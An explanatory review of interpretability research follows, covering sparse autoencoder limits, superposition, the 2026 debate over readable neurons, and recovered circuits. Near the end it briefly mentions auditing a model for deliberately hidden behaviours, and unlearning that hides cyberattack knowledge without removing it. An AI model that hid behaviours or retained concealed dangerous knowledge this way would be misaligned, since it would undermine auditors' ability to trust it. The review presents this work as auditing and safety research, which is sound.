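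The dictionary's size does not show how many features the model has. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 12 million entries were live. Templeton and colleagues said that their collection was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations. The developers of Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that many entries probably overlap and that a dictionary of 30 million would not show that a model has 30 million features.

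### What the dictionaries get wrong

An autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly. The three trained on Claude 3 Sonnet each accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% unexplained. Replacing a model's activations with their reconstruction also makes its predictions worse. A larger dictionary helps, but perhaps only up to a point. Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to results from one layer of Gemma 2 and estimated that 18.6% of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary grew. This is an extrapolation, but the errors were partly predictable and tended to occur in the same contexts at every dictionary size, so they are unlikely to be just noise.

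The part of the activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a good deal. Samuel Marks and colleagues traced circuits through autoencoder entries and kept the reconstruction errors as separate parts of the circuit. Removing those errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Part of the problem is the training objective, which rewards reproducing whatever varies most, whether or not the model uses it. Dan Braun and colleagues found an autoencoder that used 593 entries to represent a single direction with high variance and almost no effect on the output. When they trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output instead, the added loss fell by more than half at the same sparsity.

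A dictionary may also split one feature into several entries. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that splitting can improve the score on the objective even when a feature has no finer parts. They generated data from two features in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, they also found that a simple either-or property of a sentence was spread over at least ten entries, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

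Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both are active on "short". A faithful dictionary uses two entries with a strength of 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. But training can fold the S direction into the entry for "short". That entry alone then reconstructs the word perfectly, and the penalty falls to about 1.4λ, because two perpendicular directions of length 1 have a sum of length √2. The entry for words beginning with S is now inactive on "short", although it still looks like a clean S detector on its strongest examples.

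David Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2. An entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and when they switched off the entry for "short", the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply. Averaged over many such tests, absorption rates reached about 35% in some dictionaries. A design called the Matryoshka autoencoder forces small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. In one comparison, it reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Researchers have mostly tested the design on first letters, so how well it works for other concepts is less clear.

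Two training runs find partly the same entries. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 entries on the same model and found a close match in the second for 94% of the entries in the first. In experiments by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, the entries that recurred carried most of the useful information, while the unstable ones tended to describe the same small region of the space in different ways. Changing the dictionary's size casts more doubt on the idea that the entries are basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, and could account for about 55% of their variance by building each one from roughly four directions that were more basic.

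Imperfect dictionaries can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions on data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person then read the descriptions of 67 entries that influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group the classifier did worst on rose from 24% to 76%, whereas switching off the same number of random entries had no effect. But when researchers know which concept they are looking for, simpler methods usually do better. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that directions fitted to labelled examples detected them more reliably than autoencoder entries did. The autoencoder's main advantage is that it can find concepts nobody thought to label.

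### Superposition in trained networks

Four years after *Toy Models*, Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Shi and colleagues also list the question as open. Proving it would require naming the features in a layer, setting a standard for how accurately a reader must recover them, and showing that more features meet that standard than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues found no report of such a count for any trained network.

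Polysemantic neurons don't by themselves show that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. If one neuron holds the sum of a cat signal and a car signal, and another holds the difference, both are polysemantic, but they store only two features between them, and adding or subtracting their values recovers each signal perfectly. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random initial weights may place several features closest to the same neuron, and that a training pressure towards sparse activity can then keep them there. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a large model comes from each cause.

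Readable autoencoder entries don't prove superposition either, because the method can also find interpretable directions in a network without it. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found somewhat better evidence in the Pythia language models. Some neurons in the early layers responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three neurons identified one such word almost perfectly, as one would expect if the neurons shared their features. But they did not try to show that the models had more features than neurons.

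Yizhou Liu and colleagues studied the output end of language models, where each token in the vocabulary has a direction and there are far more tokens than dimensions. In a toy model with heavy superposition, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, and real models fit the same pattern. This supports superposition at the last step of the computation, but they did not measure the intermediate layers. Whether a network relies on superposition may also depend on its type. In a 2026 study of a transformer that forecasts time series, enlarging the dictionary for one layer changed performance by only about 0.2%, and the author concluded that the model didn't need superposition to forecast well.

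The worked example above treats every overlap as a source of error, which is right for features that occur independently, but real features often occur together. Lucas Prieto and colleagues showed in 2026 that overlapping directions can then help, because each active feature strengthens the reading of the others active with it. Their toy networks arranged correlated features in clusters and circles. Earlier work had found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles inside language models, and some researchers took each circle for a single two-dimensional feature. Prieto's result suggests that each circle might instead be a set of ordinary one-dimensional features that the model has compressed.

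Computing with features is harder than storing them. A 2025 toy network by Braun and colleagues seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. A network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.0833, and theirs did better. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network's residual stream mixed a little of each input into the others, so the training target was effectively ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is the matrix that mixes the inputs. The neurons lowered the loss by fitting the Mx term.

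When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing term, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A larger M gave a larger advantage, up to a limit. They also trained a network with the mixing term, then continued training without it, and its loss went straight back to the level of the simple solution. So the mixing had not merely helped training find a clever method. Stefan Heimersheim, one of the paper's authors, has since reported with Francisco Ferreira da Silva that a version trained to reduce the fourth power of its errors, instead of the square, probably does compute in superposition. The fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, so ignoring half of the functions becomes a poor solution.

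## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, withdrew the usual explanation of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that people can now understand most neurons in current language models directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* in 2020 and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so benefits if customers believe that models can be read.

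The essay is almost 26,000 words long and is presented as a working hypothesis. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought it used the word "readable" too broadly, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

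Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether anyone can describe what a neuron does, whether the description is complete, and whether descriptions of neurons explain how a model behaves. Cammarata's evidence is mostly about the first question.

### Two old examples, read again

In the early work on InceptionV1, researchers often studied a neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, explains why Cammarata now distrusts those images. The network's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images whether or not the neuron detected animals. His group changed the method so that the generated images activated the network as real photographs do. They also looked at what suppressed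 each neuron most.

Under the new interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. A fox's pointed face, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. This is a better hypothesis than "cats or cars" because it predicts how the neuron will respond to pictures that contain neither.

The other example is a circuit from *Zoom In* in which a neuron that detected cars fed into several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that a later layer could read it out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. His group traced the circuit again, switched off parts of it, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect a left-right symmetrical object facing the camera directly.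 The signal from a front-facing car passes through them on its way to neurons that detect cars, and the signal from a front-facing dog passes through them on its way to neurons that detect dogs.

*Zoom In* gave only this one circuit as an example of superposition, and Cammarata knows of no other published one. If he is right, the hypothesis loses its best-known illustration in a trained network. Some other evidence still supports it, including findings by Wes Gurnee and colleagues in the Pythia models.

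### InceptionV1 retrained

The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest to read. Researchers used to estimate that people could understand about 5% of its neurons. Cammarata attributes this to architectural faults that made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools that made the layer look less readable than it was. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary architectural improvements that designers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret and that the rest of the network is broadly legible too. What counts as easy is a matter of judgement, but he has put the neurons online for anyone to inspect.

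The designers of those improvements wanted networks to learn better, and the networks became easier to read as a side effect.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to all cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis suggests that a network short of neurons will instead start to pack unrelated features together.

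Leiphone describes a harsher version of this test, in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

This result doesn't contradict what Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks. Those networks were trained on made-up, independent features, so there was no broader category for a neuron to cover, whereas curves at ten different angles obviously share one. Real data probably contains both sorts of features, and the experiment with ten neurons shows only what happened to the features that this layer kept.

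Older evidence also supports the other side. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the set already known from single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Cammarata, by contrast, observed that autoencoder entries responded several times more broadly than the network's own neurons. Autoencoders can split a feature that has no finer parts, so the 2024 result does not prove superposition. But a researcher who had labelled every neuron correctly would still have missed the additional curve detectors, because no single neuron corresponded to them.

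### Poles, and an audit of a language model

Cammarata's best-known figure concerns neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons with a ReLU never output a negative number, but most current language models use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from its input:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and a u of 2 gives about −0.3.

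The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. An activation of −5.7 therefore pushes the stream in the opposite direction from an activation of 5.7. Positive and negative activations can also occur in quite different texts, so researchers often describe them separately.

*Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, records how the language model Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when its residual stream was pushed in each of the two directions, along a neuron's output vector or against it, for each of its 442,368 neurons. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. When pushed along the output vector of one neuron in layer 7, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." The pushes were at least half as long as the residual stream itself, and only another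 language model has checked the labels. The collection therefore shows what these directions can do to a model, but provides much less evidence about what the neurons do in ordinary use.

In a larger model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond a little to related things. Around 7% do two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

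Measurements from 2023 were far less encouraging. Researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The change from 1.7% to 90% reflects different models, better tools and a different standard of success, and nobody has separated their effects.

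Cammarata cautions that the audit behind the 90% figure is preliminary, and that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. It seemed to respond to some unrelated text as well, until the team noticed that in many of those cases the next word was "boat", which their tool had missed because it looked only at the text before each token. Cammarata says he would have left the number out, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

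### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for most of what still looks like polysemanticity. A neuron responds to a narrow set of inputs early in training, then gradually extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also responded to "diy", and later still to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would see no connection between the letters and the phrase.

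In Leiphone's example from images, the responses of a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spread to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli.

The rapeseed neuron shows both the appeal and the weakness of the idea. A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a plausible story about a finished neuron is poor evidence. Snapshots taken during training are much better evidence because they can show whether each new response appeared next to an old one. Cammarata has watched neurons grow this way and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original, messier architecture and tracked the neurons that were hardest to read, they had also grown by adding responses close to existing ones.

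Even if the account is right, a reader can't tell from the rapeseed neuron's activation whether the picture contains a flower, a dog or broccoli. Cammarata calls a neuron "clean" if its responses belong together for a reason, so a clean neuron need not stand for only one thing.

### Three tests on one model

The technical companion promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router picks a few experts for each token. The paper names three ways neurons could have turned out to be hopeless units of study and tests each one.

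Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons matter only in large combinations, through the combined effect of many small activations. They kept the strongest 7.8% of activations among the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

They call this effect modest, and it is surprisingly small given how much they removed, but it isn't negligible. At a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to lowering the probability of every correct token by about 6%. In Shazeer's experiment, the best gated layer reduced the loss by only 2.6%, and builders thought that was enough to make the layer worth adopting.

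The next possibility was that each neuron responds strongly to so many different things that no short description could cover them. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

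Finally, the descriptions might have been too vague to predict when a neuron would fire. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which a second model used to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text. The second model was 95% accurate, but the comparison was easy. If a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado, even a description as loose as "American places" would score well, because random text seldom mentions any.

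In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues used the description to simulate the neuron token by token. They removed the neuron's strong activations, which did some damage to the model's predictions, and put the simulated activations in their place. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and the best possible replacement could undo 8 of them, the simulation would undo about 5.8. Agents also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions worked on new text, which is good evidence that they capture what the neurons respond to.

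In all three tests, strong activations affected the model more and were easier to describe. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activations.

### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. Most descriptions of a neuron instead list the inputs that make it fire. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

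One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about password-cracking software and on a prompt about the Bible. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, and an automated description based on those inputs didn't mention John.

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that represented both cats and cars would have to add some of each concept whenever it fired, even if the picture showed only one of them. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure depends on how well their method reads concepts from a vector, because any concept the method misses isn't counted.

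They addressed two other standard objections to studying neurons. One is that representations change from layer to layer, so a description that works in one layer would mean nothing in another. They moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stand for concepts related to that fact.

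Research at Transluce, another laboratory that studies AI models, had also supported the case for neurons before Cammarata's essay appeared, so that case doesn't depend on Goodfire's work alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder entries do, and used this result to build an automated method for tracing circuits. A researcher tracing how a model reached an answer can therefore use neurons without having to follow more units.

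### Where superposition could survive

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition in the rest of a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the layers of neurons.

Part of the argument is that the stream needs compression much more than any single layer of neurons does, because all 73,728 neurons in Shazeer's model wrote to a stream with 768 entries. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. A Goodfire method for splitting a layer's weights into working components also found fewer components than neurons, whereas a layer that computed in superposition should have more.

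On this view, the neurons could be fairly clean while the residual stream, the vector that connects them, is crowded. Templeton and colleagues used autoencoders on the residual stream, so finding clean neurons would not show that the autoencoders were unnecessary there.

### How much the descriptions leave out

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed loss to rise by 2.9%, as Goodfire had, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

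In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
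| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Which trend matters depends on the purpose. A falling share supports the claim that neurons are selective. But the number matters more to someone who wants to follow everything that contributes to a prediction, and 286,000 neurons for a single token is far more than a person could read.

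The group also questioned the 7.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, lowers that to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model and thought the result might differ there.

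A description can also fail because researchers tested it on the wrong texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability largely for surprising cases, such as harmful behaviour nobody has yet observed. testingthewaters proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, rare "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and made-up patterns the model must learn from the prompt alone. The post also suggests, as a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

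This objection applies especially to the 2.9%, because loss is an average over a great deal of text. A behaviour that appears in one passage out of ten thousand hardly affects that average, so the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could be essential to that behaviour without the test showing it.

### From neurons to behaviour

The sharpest critics doubted that labelling neurons would lead to an understanding of a model. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports their replies, summarizing an article that MIT Technology Review published on 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay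 gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they count different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles whose main job someone can state. A person could label every neuron in a model this way without being able to explain how it plans a proof or why it gave a false answer. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study showed how large the gap between labeling parts and explaining behavior can be.

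Cammarata accepts part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He argues that researchers can now proceed as in ordinary science, by forming hypotheses about neurons and circuits and testing them at scale with AI agents. Readable parts would make such hypotheses easier to form, which complete data alone had not done.

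The best evidence on whether neuron descriptions are useful comes from a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what made them fire and what they output, then used them to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

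Shone and Dunlap also compared models neuron by neuron before and after further training, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. They then examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how. An auditor can learn this much from a limited set of neurons without understanding the rest of the model.

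## Algorithms recovered from trained networks, and how such findings are checked

For a few narrow abilities, researchers have worked out the whole method a network uses. The most complete example is a small transformer that adds numbers.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly learned those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 training steps, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

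A programmer would write this task as an addition and a subtraction. The network instead treats each number as a position on a dial with 113 marks. Moving a hand 100 marks and then another 20 takes it once around the dial and on to mark 7, which makes a separate subtraction unnecessary.

The network records the hand's position with the cosine and sine of its angle. For a number a, the angle is w·a, where

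w = 2πk/113

The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many marks the hand moves for each unit added. To combine two numbers, the network uses identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The first grid of weights, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of a and b. The attention layer and the neurons carry out the multiplications approximately. The last weights then score every possible answer c using

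cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.

One dial would barely separate the answers, since the correct one scores 1 and the closest wrong one scores 0.998. The network uses five dials, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because an answer that is nearly right on one dial is usually far off on some of the others.

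Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and then against the network's behaviour. If the account is right, the weights leading from the neurons to the answers should consist of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Those ten waves reproduce the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. The researchers also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the formula, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.

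They also removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. In another test they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the last weights use. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account from addition to other operations, such as combining permutations, using matrices in place of rotations.

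When researchers used the same waves to analyse a network trained on multiplication modulo a prime, it seemed to use all the frequencies at once, and some concluded that its method was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this result to the choice of waves. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. With waves defined on the exponents, the network's weights become sparse again, and multiplication turns out to be addition on a dial labelled by exponent.

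So a network can look unreadable because the reader has picked the wrong coordinates. But someone who tries enough coordinates will eventually find some that make anything look neat. That risk is small here because the mathematics of multiplication singles out these coordinates without any searching, though no such theory exists for most of what a language model does.

### Curve detectors written by hand

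InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. *Curve Detectors*, the first of two articles on these neurons, studies them partly because researchers can easily generate artificial curves to test them with, and partly because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which everyone agrees such networks detect.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds its curve neurons. The early layers combine edges into lines and then into rough curves, and the curve neurons combine lines and rough curves. Each curve neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect lines tangent to its arc at each point. The circuit contains about 50,000 weights, but most of its neurons are rotated copies of each other, so a person has to understand only about a fiftieth as much.

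Chris Olah then tried to rebuild the circuit from the explanation alone. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he calls the result a "clean room reimplementation". He wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without looking at the original weights. The handwritten curve neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of sizes and angles.

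This is a demanding test, because no one can work out specific numbers from a vague explanation. The handwritten neurons handled colours and textures less well than the trained ones, so Olah's explanation covered how the circuit handles shape but missed part of what makes it work on photographs.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models completes repeated patterns. Suppose a text begins "Ada Quill waved" and "Ada" appears again later. A model with this circuit will predict "Quill" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

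The circuit uses two attention heads. A head is one of several units in an attention layer, each with its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it takes information from and what it copies. The first head copies information about each token into the stream of the token after it, so the stream at "Quill" records that the previous token was "Ada". The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At the second "Ada", it attends to a position whose stream records "Ada" as the previous token. That position is "Quill", which the head copies into the prediction. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives the general form, in which the model predicts B after seeing A, B and later A again.

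The second head depends on the first, because without it the stream at "Quill" would contain nothing about "Ada" for the search to match. Researchers can see this dependence without running the model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) explains that multiplying the weight matrices of heads in different layers shows which heads use one another's output. Researchers can also easily test the circuit on behaviour by giving the model a list of random words followed by the same list again. Grammar and meaning don't help the model predict the next word in the repeated list, but the copying rule does.

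In a 2022 paper in Transformer Circuits Thread, Catherine Olsson and colleagues explored the larger hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They also found a sudden change during training that nobody had described before. The two-step circuit is well established and has since inspired new architectures. The claim that it explains most in-context learning is harder to prove, since a large model can use earlier text in many ways that don't involve copying.

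### Tracing a production model

In March 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied a more general method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model. The first step was to train a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, in this case 30 million, but it learns to produce the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input, so the features can stand in for the neurons in a calculation.

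For each prompt, the researchers run the substitute and add a correction wherever it differs from the real model. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and show these contributions in a diagram called an attribution graph. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The method takes the attention patterns directly from the original model, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

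In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also showed a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

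In a second example, Claude was given a line ending in "grab it" and wrote a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the predicted last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

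The researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they write that even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some of their experiments are also weaker evidence than they appear. The technique holds early layers at fixed values while the researchers change a feature, which guarantees that certain effects inside the model will match the graph. Changes in the model's answers are better evidence because the technique does not guarantee them.

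Grouping features by hand also limited how many graphs anyone could study. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features using their descriptions. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. They then processed 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had a model pick out the interesting ones for people to read. A labelled group is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone suppresses or swaps it, so testing becomes the bottleneck once labelling is automatic.

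The broadest claim of 2026 is Cammarata's about the readability of single neurons. The most ambitious claim about how a model is organised came in July, when Anthropic researchers reported in a paper on Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude keeps a small set of representations that it can describe, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Neither result is an algorithm that a person could write down and run, like the one recovered for modular addition.

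### Testing an explanation

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary. Olah removed a neuron for right-facing animal heads and necks from InceptionV1, and the network began to misclassify animals facing right. These errors could have been predicted from the neuron's label, so they are better evidence for the label than a general fall in accuracy would be. Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistors" show how badly ablation can mislead without such a prediction.

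A sufficiency test does the reverse and keeps only the proposed circuit. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a circuit from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, that failed this test. With only the circuit left, performance was about as bad as with everything removed, and no better than with the same number of randomly chosen features.

The experiment then restored the other features, starting with the most active. With the random set in place of the circuit, performance stayed near the floor however many were restored. The behaviour therefore depended on something in the circuit, but the circuit could not produce it alone. Without this comparison, it would have been hard to tell whether the circuit mattered or any large group of active features would have been enough.

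An explanation should also predict something that nobody used in building it. Swapping the Texas features for California ones tested such a prediction. If the Texas features had only accompanied the word "Dallas", without affecting the answer, the swap would not be expected to make the model answer "Sacramento".

Rebuilding a circuit is an even stricter check, as the curve detectors showed. People can also write transformers from scratch, and recently language models have done so. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes one that reverses the order of three three-letter words. It has one attention head and no neurons. At each step, a formula gives the position of the next letter to copy, and the head attends to that position and copies the letter. Such a network is easy to explain because its weights were chosen to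 carry out a known procedure. It shows that transformer weights can hold a readable program, but it is little evidence of whether training produces one.

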